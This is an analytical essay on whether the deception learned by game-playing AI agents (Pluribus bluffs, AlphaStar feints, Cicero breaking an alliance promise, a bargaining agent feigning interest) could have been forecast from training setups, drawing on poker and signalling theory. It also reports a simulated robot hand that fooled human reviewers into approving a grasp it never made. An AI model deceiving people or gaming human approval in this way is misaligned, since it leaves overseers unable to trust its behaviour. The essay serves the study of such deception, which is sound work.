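# Could the dishonesty of game-playing AI agents have been predicted from their training?

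## What strategic dishonesty is and what it means to predict it

Strategic dishonesty in a game-playing AI agent is behaviour that gives other players false beliefs and persists because it helps the agent score. Agents trained on poker, bargaining, the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy have all learned it in training, without any instruction from their designers to mislead. The question is whether someone could have foreseen it from the training setup alone, meaning everything designers fix before training starts: the reward, the rules of the environment, the data, the opponents and the learning method.

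The behaviour takes several forms. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed in a hand against five professionals. It did not hold the best cards but made the kind of large bet that normally signals strength, and the other players folded. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, feinted by sending forces towards places it was not going to attack, as a distraction. Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy, a war game in which players make and break alliances, broke a commitment when it reached a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia and later attacked Russia. A commitment counts as broken if the speaker does not make the move it stated, whatever it intended when speaking. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues (2023; published in a journal in 2024), describes all three cases.

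*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example of feigned interest, a bargaining trick. An agent and a human had to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. The agent first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the worthless books as if this were a concession. It got both hats, for the maximum of 10 points, and the human got 6.

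### How such agents learn

An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action. Its environment consists of the rules, the other players and what each player can see. The reward is a number the agent receives from the environment, such as chips won or points for a deal. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many games, and an algorithm makes the choices that preceded high rewards more likely in later games.

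Lewis and colleagues trained their agent with a simple procedure. At the end of each negotiation, the algorithm subtracted the average score so far from the agent's score and used the difference to raise or lower the probability of every word the agent had sent, with more weight on later words. The calculation did not consider whether a message was true, so it treated a misleading offer and an honest one the same if they led to the same score.

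Imitation training adjusts a model to reproduce recorded human moves or messages, regardless of how they scored. Lewis and colleagues began by training a model this way on 5,808 dialogues between people. Those people were generally honest, so a model of them would assign a low probability to a deceptive message, even where it might earn a high reward. Any forecast therefore has to consider the training method, because the same bargaining game can produce a fairly honest agent if training rewards imitating people, or a deceptive one if it rewards scoring points.

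What an agent learns also depends on its opponents. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Fortune (2019) reported that Pluribus learned entirely from millions of poker hands played this way. A trick that works only on a naive opponent tends to lose its value in self-play because the copies also adapt.

The incentive to lie also depends on the structure of the game. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* lists checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker as examples. Telling an opponent something true and useful in such a game can only hurt the teller. Bargaining and Diplomacy are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two bargainers who fail to agree both score zero, so each needs the other to believe at least some of its messages, and a liar who destroys that trust may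 lose more than the lie gained.

Game theorists analyse both types by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. If the equilibrium includes bluffing, an agent whose training brings it close to that equilibrium will bluff.

### Deception with and without intent

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. To meet this definition, a system's behavior must follow a regular pattern linked to whatever its training promotes, but the system need not have beliefs, goals or intentions. They argue that it is hard to settle whether AI systems have such states, and that people are at risk from the deception even while the question is open.

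Many philosophers use a stricter definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Chisholm and Feehan dissented in 1977 and allowed for unintentional deception. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham likewise separated the survey's many examples from the question of whether the systems had acted "intentionally".

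A simulated robot hand shows why the choice of definition matters. Researchers at OpenAI trained it to grasp a ball, with human approval as the reward. The reviewers watched from one camera angle, and the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to grasp the ball without touching it, and the reviewers approved. Park and colleagues count this as deception, though they note that the system had no explicit awareness of the reviewers. The traditional definition excludes the case, because a program with no awareness of an audience cannot intend the audience to believe anything.

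Intent can be defined from behaviour, without guessing about minds. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) say that an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer favour its policy over an alternative were that outcome guaranteed anyway. By this test the robot hand may well qualify after all, because if approval were guaranteed, there would be no reason to favour hovering in front of the camera.

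*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as camouflage. The next is conditioned deception, a misleading habit that is innate or learnt. The highest is tactical deception, the sophisticated social kind that biologists have documented in primates and crows. Strategic dishonesty, as defined above, starts at the conditioned level. This starting point is useful for a question about training because a prediction made before the agent exists can draw on its reward and the game's rules, but not on its intentions.

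A definition that leaves out intent can include outputs that only look like lies, a problem Shkolnikov (2026) raises in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. For example, a machine might toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and denies it. The transcript looks like a lie, but nothing in the machine selected the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov finds the definition of Park and colleagues too coarse for tracing causes, since it also covers language models that repeat popular misconceptions only because those misconceptions are common in human writing. The clause "persists because it helps the agent score" is meant to exclude the coin machine, as well as repeated misconceptions when misleading the listener brings no advantage.

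One can test whether the clause applies. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for a signal that becomes more likely as it benefits the sender more, that recurs in similar situations, and that demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. Poker bluffing, which Shkolnikov uses as the baseline, is the easy case because misrepresenting a hand can raise expected winnings. Cicero's promises and the statements of language models are much harder to test.

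"Dishonesty" does not imply wrongdoing here. Poker players, for example, accept that others will bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Carson's example of two cynical negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. On Carson's account neither is lying, because neither vouches for what he says. People can also deceive without words. Kant's example was packing a bag, as though for a holiday, to catch a thief. A poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand is deceiving in the same way.

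### Kind, rate and occasion

A prediction about dishonesty can cover what form it will take, how often it will occur and in which situations. A small game from Sahbane and colleagues shows that such a prediction can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees the move and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

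Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending as if it were strong, so weak signallers defend too. The target now sees every signaller defend, and its best choice is still not to attack, since nine in ten signallers are strong. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

The rules and payoffs are thus enough to predict, before any training, that the signaller will falsely show strength whenever it is weak, which happens in one game out of ten. Averaged over all games, the misleading policy earns 2.9 and the honest one 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues then trained an agent on the game, holding the target's strategy fixed. Without safeguards, the agent learned the deceptive policy.

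If the chance of strength falls from 0.9 to 0.4, weak signallers can no longer all defend in equilibrium, because most defenders would be weak and the target would attack them. In the new equilibrium, a weak signaller defends two times in three, and the target attacks half of the defenders. At these rates, a weak signaller expects 1 point from either move, and a defender is as likely to be strong as weak. The kind of dishonesty is the same as before, and it still occurs only when the signaller is weak, but it now occurs in four games out of ten instead of one. A designer who mistook one probability for the other would have predicted the right kind of dishonesty but been wrong about its frequency by a factor of four.

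Real environments are harder to analyze. Sahbane and colleagues concede that their games last a single step and that one can work out the best policies on paper. They also acknowledge that their test for deception might become intractable in larger problems, because it checks every possible situation.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Park and colleagues explain the game-playing cases similarly. They say that agents learned to deceive where deception was the best way to do well at the training task, which is especially likely when the task is to win a game with a social element. The little war game fits that explanation well. But they offered it in 2023, after Pluribus, AlphaStar and Cicero had played. Their survey also covers only systems that did deceive, leaving out any that stayed honest when lying would have helped them, so it doesn't measure how reliably the incentive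 produces deception.

The survey also contains a tension. Park and colleagues conclude from Cicero that AI systems "can still unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to build honest ones. But if deception appears wherever it is the best strategy, Cicero's deception should have been expected. If it did surprise people, the general explanation was not enough to forecast from, perhaps because the designers' honesty measures made it unclear what the best strategy would be. Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so once circumstances trigger it. They give no rate, and the claim would be hard to disprove because a system that stayed honest might not have met its trigger.

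To turn the explanation into something that could fail, one can put four questions to each case.

- Did the reward pay for misleading others? A score for winning usually can. It does so only if a false belief in another player's head changes that player's moves to the agent's advantage.
- Did the rules leave room for it? Hidden information does, whether hidden cards or the unseen parts of a StarCraft map. So does talk that binds nobody, and so does weak punishment for a player whom others catch lying.
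- Could the learner find it? A profitable trick may need a long sequence of moves that random exploration almost never hits upon. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, name the discovery of novel strategies as one of the main challenges of that game. Human records can supply a trick ready-made, or make it rarer if the humans were honest.
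- Had anyone said so before training? Silence does not prove that a behaviour was unpredictable. It may only mean that nobody had asked.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable than it was once one knows it, makes all four questions harder to answer fairly. After watching Pluribus bluff, anyone can find reasons in the rules of poker to expect bluffing, but the same person might have found reasons to expect a dozen other behaviours that never appeared. A case therefore counts as predictable only if people could have predicted it from what they knew before the run. This rule excludes game transcripts, as well as any explanation in the paper that announces the results, unless there is evidence that the explanation predates the run.

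A remark by Lewis and colleagues shows how strict this requirement is. While describing their method, they observe that a deceptive message may score well even though the imitation model assigns it a low probability. The reasoning is sound and relies only on the training setup. But the remark appears in the same paper as the feigned interest in books, so it cannot establish what the team expected when training began. Work already in print by then counts in full, whether or not its authors had machines in mind.

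## What game theory had shown about bluffing and lying before agents were trained

The oldest relevant work is about poker. The mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann each reduced the game to a few rules and worked out the best way to play it. In both versions, the best player sometimes bets on a weak hand. Neither calculation included nerve, facial expressions or the opponent's character.

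### Borel's and von Neumann's poker

Harford (2006) points out in *The poker machine* that most of the important information in poker is private, so players have to guess at it from what the others do. In 1928 von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has an equilibrium, as long as the players may randomise, for instance by betting one time in three with a certain card. All the equilibria of such a game give a player the same average score, which game theorists call the value of the game. Simplified poker therefore had to have a solution, and theorists could calculate whether it involved bluffing.

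Ferguson and Ferguson compare the two versions in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. In both, each of two players puts one chip into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player may bet a fixed amount. The second player then either folds, giving up the pot, or calls, and the higher hand wins everything. The versions differ only when the first player does not bet. In Borel's, from a 1938 book, that player loses the pot. In von Neumann's, from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with Oskar Morgenstern), the higher hand wins the pot immediately.

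Suppose the bet in von Neumann's game is two chips, the same as the pot. The first player should bet with the best two-ninths of hands and the worst ninth, and check (decline to bet) with the rest, so a third of all bets are bluffs. This is the proportion at which an opponent with a middling hand breaks even by calling, since a call risks two chips to win four. If bluffs were rarer, this opponent would always fold and strong hands would earn less. If they were more common, the opponent would always call and the bluffs would lose money.

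Ferguson and Ferguson explain why the first player in von Neumann's game should bluff with the very worst hands. A bluff usually loses if the opponent calls, whatever the hand, so bluffing wastes a middling hand that might have won if the player had checked. This reason doesn't apply to Borel's game, where not betting always loses the pot. With a two-chip bet, the first player in Borel's game must bluff with a quarter of all hands, but can pick them from anywhere in the lower half without changing the value of the game. The rules of both games determine how often to bluff, but only von Neumann's determine which hands to use.

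How often von Neumann's first player bluffs also depends on the size of the bet. If the bet is B chips, the player bluffs with a share B/((B + 1)(B + 4)) of hands, which is 10% for one chip, about 11% for two and about 6.5% for ten. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists if the player can choose among many bet sizes. In the equilibrium that replaces it, the player still bluffs with low hands, but at random.

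### Three-card poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) cuts the deck to three cards, here called Jack, Queen and King, so that the whole game can be worked out by hand. Each player puts in one chip, the ante, and draws a card. The player who acts first, the opener, either checks or bets one more chip. If the opener checks, the other player, the responder, can also check or bet. If both check, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins two.

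Nobody should call a bet with a Jack, which can't win, or fold a King, which can't lose. Betting with a Queen gains nothing, because a Jack will fold and a King will call. A bet therefore means either a King or a bluff with a Jack.

Now suppose the opener holds the Queen and checks, and the responder bets. Before the bet, the responder was equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. The King always bets here. Let the Jack bet with probability b. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, so on average it earns

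(2b − 2)/(1 + b).

Folding earns −1. The two are equal when 2b − 2 = −1 − b, which gives b = 1/3.

No other rate is stable. If the responder bluffed more often, the opener would call with every Queen, and each bluff would lose two chips instead of the one lost by checking. If the responder bluffed less often, the opener would fold every Queen, and the responder would then gain by bluffing with every Jack. By similar reasoning, the responder must call an opening bet a third of the time when holding a Queen.

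Similarly, the opener must bluff with the Jack a third as often as they bet with the King, so that a responder holding the Queen is indifferent about calling. The opener can bet with the King at any rate, because betting at once does as well as checking and waiting to call, which Kuhn terms underbidding. The rate of bluffing with the Jack can therefore be anything from 0, if the opener never bets with the King, to 1/3, if they always do. Each rate in this range gives an equilibrium, provided the opener calls with the Queen with probability 1/3 plus the bluffing rate.

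With optimal play on both sides, the opener loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. We can check this by averaging over the six possible deals in the simplest equilibrium, where the opener never opens with a bet. We can also use Kuhn's payoffs to work out what would happen if the rules banned the responder from bluffing, a case he did not consider. The responder would then bet after a check only with a King, so the opener could safely fold a Queen. The opener would do best to bet every King and bluff with a third of Jacks, while the responder would still call with a third of Queens.

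| Opener's card | Responder's card | Opener's average score if the responder may bluff | Opener's average score if the responder may not bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 | −1 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +4/3 |
| **All six deals** | | **−1/18** | **+1/18** |

The ban turns a small loss for the opener into a small profit, and costs the responder 1/9 of a chip per hand. That amount is the responder's gain from deception, which is the best score available when misleading others is allowed minus the best score when it is not. Part of the gain comes from hands on which the responder isn't bluffing, because an opener who has to worry about bluffs will sometimes call and lose two chips to a King.

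Banning the opener from bluffing doesn't reduce the opener's expected winnings as long as the responder can bluff, because never bluffing was already one of the opener's best strategies. If neither player may bluff, the opener's expected winnings are 0, and allowing only the opener to bluff raises them by 1/18 of a chip. Whether a player has any reason to mislead can therefore depend on whether the opponent can mislead.

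Kuhn's game therefore gives someone trying to predict a trained agent an exact bluffing rate for the responder but only a range for the opener. The responder bluffs with a third of Jacks after a check, but the opener checks less often in some equilibria than in others, so the number of responder bluffs an observer would count also varies. Both players' bluffs together occur in anything from one hand in nine to one in six.

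Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. If it is s times the ante, the responder bluffs with a share s/(2 + s) of Jacks. This share reaches 49% at 1.9 times the ante, but drops to zero above twice the ante. The opener never opens with a bet at these sizes, so when the responder has the Jack, the opener is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King. Making a Queen fold improves the responder's result by two antes, and running into a King loses an extra s antes, so when s is more than 2 the bluff loses more than it gains on average. The opener can choose how often to bluff only when the bet exactly equals the ante. The opener must bluff at the rate s/(2 + s) if the bet is smaller, and never bluff if it is larger.

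It is debatable whether an equilibrium bluff gives the opponent a false belief, since the opponent knows how often to expect one. In a single hand, a bluff does move the opponent's belief away from the truth. An opener with the Queen starts out thinking the responder is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King, but after the responder bets should put the chance of a Jack at only one in four, even if the responder has the Jack and is bluffing. Over many hands, however, that estimate is exactly right, because a quarter of the bets the opener faces with a Queen are bluffs.

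All these results concern two-player games. Kuhn noted that the limit to two players was his only simplification that did more than keep the arithmetic manageable, and some later poker programs dropped it.

### Messages that cost nothing

A poker player who bluffs loses chips if the opponent calls, but a negotiator may lose nothing by making a promise or a claim. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

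Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through a version with simple numbers that can be applied to an office budget. Suppose a department head knows how much a project needs, and every amount from zero to $1 million is equally likely. A finance director wants to grant exactly that amount. The head wants the same amount plus a fixed extra, called the bias. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the grant and the amount that person wants.

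Complete honesty can't last, because if the director believed every figure, the head would add the bias to each one. But the head can honestly give a vaguer report. With a bias of $100,000, the head can report only whether the project needs more or less than $300,000. The director then grants the middle of the reported range, $150,000 or $650,000. A head whose project needs exactly $300,000 would like $400,000, which is equally far from both grants. One who needs less prefers the small grant and one who needs more prefers the large one, so neither gains by lying.

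In general, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If the bias is a fraction b of the whole scale, the scale can be divided into N ranges, each with its own message, only when 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the head's messages carry no information. How much true information the messages carry therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge, which a designer can often determine from the reward.

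Whatever the bias, the model also has an uninformative equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. If the director ignores everything the head says, the head has no reason to say anything informative, and if the head's messages contain no information, the director is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that players would settle on the most informative equilibrium available, and Wolitzky describes later work that supports this under extra conditions. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected part of the original proof and confirmed the theorem.) Without such conditions, the payoffs limit how informative talk can be but do not guarantee that it will be informative at all.

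In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as if their messages carried no information, so two poker players gain nothing by discussing their cards. In mixed-motive games, a player can sometimes benefit from telling the truth. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods, knows how much each is worth to a buyer, and cares only about making a sale. Truthfully saying which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Naming the wrong one would not raise it further, so the seller has no reason to lie, even without caring about honesty. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because a seller with a slight private preference for selling one good might recommend it regardless.

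These models assume that lying has no cost. Other models assume that speakers can stay silent but cannot say anything false, for example because every claim comes with proof. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two assumptions as ends of a continuum, with lies that carry some cost in between. A designer chooses a point on that continuum, knowingly or not, when deciding whether agents can send free text and whether anything penalises false statements.

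### Lies about plans, and feints

The department head's two messages are vague but true. Even if the head habitually inflated the figures, the director would know by how much and would discount them. Standard theory has trouble explaining how a lie could succeed, because it assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Crawford (2001) makes this criticism in slides for *Lying for Strategic Advantage* and sets out to explain lies about a player's intentions.

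Crawford (2003) uses the example of the Allied landing in France in 1944, when the Allies feigned an attack on Calais and landed in Normandy. If both sides had been perfectly rational, and known it, the Germans would have ignored any costless message about the landing site. Crawford's model includes some players who are not fully rational, and rational players who take this into account. In some versions, the rational players exploit the naive ones and are not fooled themselves. In others, a fully rational sender sometimes fools a fully rational receiver, because the receiver can't tell which type of sender the message came from. Lying that is useless against opponents who expect it can therefore help the liar, under the same rules and rewards, if a few players in the population believe what they are told.

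The real deception in 1944 took resources. The Allies built plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landing. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), the source of these figures, models this kind of deception separately from talk. In the model, an attacker divides a force between two places, one of which matters more. The defender does not know which, but receives an imperfect report of where the larger part of the force is going, and then divides a force of equal size between the same two places.

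If there were no report, the attacker would send everything to the place that mattered. A feint makes sense only when somebody is watching. What it looks like depends on how good the report is:

- With a noisy report, the attacker feints every time but uses less than half of the force for it. Even a small diversion makes the report unreliable.
- With a revealing report, small feints fail because the defender can see where most of the force has gone. Using a large feint every time would fail as well, because the defender would learn to read the report backwards. The attacker therefore randomises, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half of the force to the other place.

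When the report is almost perfect, an attacker who feints needs to divert only slightly more than half the force, and the defender puts three-quarters of the defence in the place the report indicates. The attacker then gains half as much as when the report is almost worthless. As the report improves, the gain falls to zero at the boundary between the two cases. It then rises again because a smaller diversion is enough to make a more sensitive report wrong.

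Hendricks and McAfee trace the incentive to feint back to poker, where von Neumann and Morgenstern had described "inverted signalling", in which a weak player wants to look strong and a strong one wants to look weak. Likewise, an attacker wants to appear to be heading somewhere other than the target. This incentive follows from the rules of any game with hidden targets and limited forces, including StarCraft. Predicting the size and frequency of feints also requires knowing how much a player's scouts usually see, which the rules may not specify.

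### Repetition and punishment

The games so far happen once. If the same players meet again, a liar may have something to lose. Suppose that honest dealing earns a player h points per round, that a lie earns an extra g points once, and that the others respond by refusing to cooperate from then on, which leaves the liar with p points per round. After each round, the game continues with probability d. Honesty is then at least as good as lying when

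g ≤ (h − p) × d/(1 − d).

For instance, if an honest player earns 2 points a round, a punished player earns 1, and a lie brings in an extra 3, a player does at least as well by staying honest when the chance of another round is at least 3/4. The threat of punishment works better when players expect the game to last longer and when a liar has more to lose from the others' distrust.

It also depends on the others noticing the lie and knowing who told it. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish a lie told in it. The players may then stop trusting each other in that round, which removes the threat that kept them honest in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Training environments often have these weaknesses. Many games end at a fixed point, and an agent that meets a new anonymous opponent each time carries no reputation from one game to the next.

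Even when punishment can sustain honesty, it does not guarantee it, because players who never trust one another are also in equilibrium, for the same reason as in a babbling equilibrium. Repetition can also make lies harder to anticipate. Crawford's slides describe a 1985 model by Sobel in which an enemy builds a reputation as a friend and then exploits it. Until the betrayal, the enemy's record looks just like a friend's. Researchers who later trained agents on Diplomacy tried punishing broken agreements directly.

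### Robots that evolved to mislead

This theory assumes that players calculate, and it doesn't describe how they learn. A trained agent just repeats what has scored well. Researchers in Lausanne used robots that could emit light in an early test of whether blind selection would lead to the same behaviour as calculation.

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had robots forage in an arena containing food and poison. According to the review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, the robots could not tell the two sources apart, so information from another robot was valuable. The robots could emit light, which had no preset meaning. Artificial genes determined how each robot responded to what it sensed, and the genes of successful robots passed to the next generation with random mutations. In the simulations, Floreano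 and colleagues used 100 colonies of ten robots, repeated each treatment 20 times, and compared performance over the last 50 generations.

The treatments differed in how genetically similar the robots in a colony were and in whether selection favoured successful colonies or successful individuals. Useful signals evolved readily when colony members were similar and selection acted on whole colonies. When the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies performed worse. The robots had the same lights and the same kind of task in both cases, but the treatments changed whether one robot benefited from another's success. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the same factor determines how much true information is communicated.

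*The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes a later experiment in which robots competing for food accidentally gave away its location. Within a few generations the robots became good at finding the food, but they still flashed their blue lights at random. As they gathered around the food, the area became bright, and other robots could use the light to find it. Selection then quickly favoured robots that stayed dark near food. Staying dark is a weaker form of deception than sending a false signal, but it misleads robots that search for food by looking for light.

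The robots never completely stopped giving information away, however. After about 500 generations, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, around 60% of them never lit up near food, but around 10% lit up there most of the time. Among the receivers, a third were strongly drawn to blue light and another third avoided it. Mitri and colleagues called the incomplete concealment "somewhat surprising". They found in further analysis that as more robots stopped lighting up near food, the light became a poorer guide to it, so a robot that still lit up lost less by doing so. The pressure to hide therefore weakened before hiding became universal, and mutation maintained the remaining variation.

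The commentary *After 150 years of watching* cites the 2007 experiment as evidence that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity, since the robots' behaviour was simple. Competition for food gave good reason to expect concealment before the 2009 experiment began. Predicting how much concealment there would be also required a model of how selection for it weakens as it spreads, which a calculation of the best strategy for a single robot would have left out.

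## Bluffs in poker and feints in StarCraft and Stratego, 2015 to 2022

Poker researchers could prove in advance how some of their programs would end up behaving, which nobody could do for the foraging robots. These programs learned by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007 and that approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm wrote in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that every competitive program for Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, had used some variant of CFR for at least six years.

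### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A decision, in CFR, consists of everything a player can see when it is their turn to act, such as their own cards and the bets so far. The player can't tell which cards the opponent holds, so one strategy has to serve for all the possibilities. The program begins by playing at random against itself and then repeats four steps:

1. For each decision, it works out what each available action would have earned on average, given how both players currently play.
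2. It subtracts what the current strategy earned at that decision. The difference is the regret for that action.
3. It multiplies the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to this decision, and adds the result to a running total. The player's own probability of getting there stays out of the calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the updates coming even for decisions that rarely arise.
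4. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) gives the last step as a formula. The probability of action a is R⁺(a) divided by the sum of R⁺ over all actions, where R⁺(a) is the total regret for a, or zero if that total is negative.

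This arithmetic can produce a bluff, as it does in Kuhn's three-card game. Suppose the responder holds the Jack and the opener has checked. In the first round everyone plays at random, so the opener calls half of all bets. Betting the Jack therefore earns −0.5 chips on average, and checking earns −1. The current strategy, an even mixture, earns −0.75, so the regret is +0.25 for betting and −0.25 for checking. In the second round the responder therefore bluffs with every Jack. The opener also calls with every Queen in that round, because calling a random bettor earns 0 on average and folding earns −1. Once the opener is calling, a bluff loses two chips while checking loses one, and the total regret for bluffing starts to fall. The current strategy may keep shifting back and forth, but its average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, in which the responder bluffs with one Jack in three.

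*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) states the guarantee for that average strategy. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy while the other player keeps to the average. An average regret of at most ε means that no fixed strategy would have earned the player more than ε per round above what they actually earned. In a zero-sum game, one player's earnings are the other's losses, so they cancel when the two players' bounds are added, leaving 2ε. The bound on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

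This establishes that the program will approach an equilibrium, but whether that equilibrium includes bluffing depends on the game. In Kuhn's game it doesn't if the bet is more than twice the ante, so Texas hold'em needs a separate argument. Suppose a player bet only with strong hands. The opponent would do best to fold everything except strong hands, and the player could then win pots by betting with weak ones. On the last round of betting, a bluff with a hopeless hand wins the pot, P, if the opponent folds and loses the bet, b, if the opponent calls. The bluff is profitable if the opponent folds more than b/(P + b) of the time. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet, the last-round bet never exceeds the pot, so a bluff is profitable if the opponent folds more than half the time. Purely honest betting is therefore not an equilibrium, and a program close enough to equilibrium has to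 bluff.

### Cepheus and Libratus

Cepheus is a strategy for two-player limit hold'em from the University of Alberta. Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe how they computed it in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of their 2015 article. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging those that differ only by symmetry. They used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration, so an action that has long looked bad can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The calculation took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 200 computers.

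Bowling and colleagues then measured how far the result was from equilibrium, which is impossible for most trained agents. They calculated that a perfect opponent could win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Cepheus (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). At that rate, someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for twelve hours a day over 70 years might still not have won enough to show that Cepheus was beatable. The measurement matters because the classic guarantee covers the average strategy, but the team used the strategy from the final rounds, which turned out to be harder to exploit.

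Bowling and colleagues treat bluffing as long understood. They trace its mathematics to Borel and von Neumann, and quote von Neumann's remark that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Their article came out after the run, so its own remarks can't count as a forecast, but the works it cites had been in print for more than 60 years. There was no reason to doubt that a solution would include bluffs. The doubts before the run concerned computing power, and in 1997 Koller and Pfeffer had written that full-scale poker would probably never be solved.

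The details of Cepheus's play were harder to predict. Human experts disagreed about "limping", in which the dealer opens the hand by calling instead of raising, and Cepheus does it only 0.06% of the time. Strong human players often make the last permitted raise in the first round as the dealer, but Cepheus almost never does, even with a pair of aces, the best starting hand. Calling with aces hides their strength, so it misleads in the opposite direction from a bluff. Cepheus also plays more hands as the non-dealer than most people do. Bowling and colleagues add that another equilibrium strategy might differ, so no one could have derived all these frequencies from the rules alone.

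A person can work out the rate of bluffing in Kuhn's game by hand in advance. For limit hold'em, the only known way to find it was to run the calculation that produced Cepheus, so predicting the rate required the same calculation as training the agent.

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals in 2017 at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. That game has too many situations to be solved as completely as limit hold'em. Libratus approximated an equilibrium with a variant of CFR, and Brown and Sandholm explain that it searched to the end of a hand during play when the remainder was short enough. The prediction that it would bluff is slightly less certain than for limit hold'em, because the theorem covers the game that the program actually solves, and an approximation can distort the original. The approximation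 would have had to be very poor to eliminate bluffing. It could much more easily have changed how often Libratus bluffed or with which hands.

### Pluribus and the loss of the guarantee

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm moved to six-player no-limit hold'em with Pluribus. The 2023 version of *AI Deception* wrongly credits Pluribus with the first superhuman play at "heads-up" (two-player) no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm list two-player no-limit poker among the games that programs had already mastered. The error matters because it puts Pluribus in the class of games where the guarantee holds.

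With six players, the guarantee fails, and the average strategies need not form an equilibrium. A player's past results depend on which strategies the five opponents used together, and averaging each opponent's strategy separately loses that information. CFR still keeps regret low in such games and eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

Even playing an equilibrium might not help. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a circular road and want to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing the sellers evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If each seller picks a spot from a different equilibrium, they end up badly placed. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans consistently rather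 than to meet any particular theoretical target.

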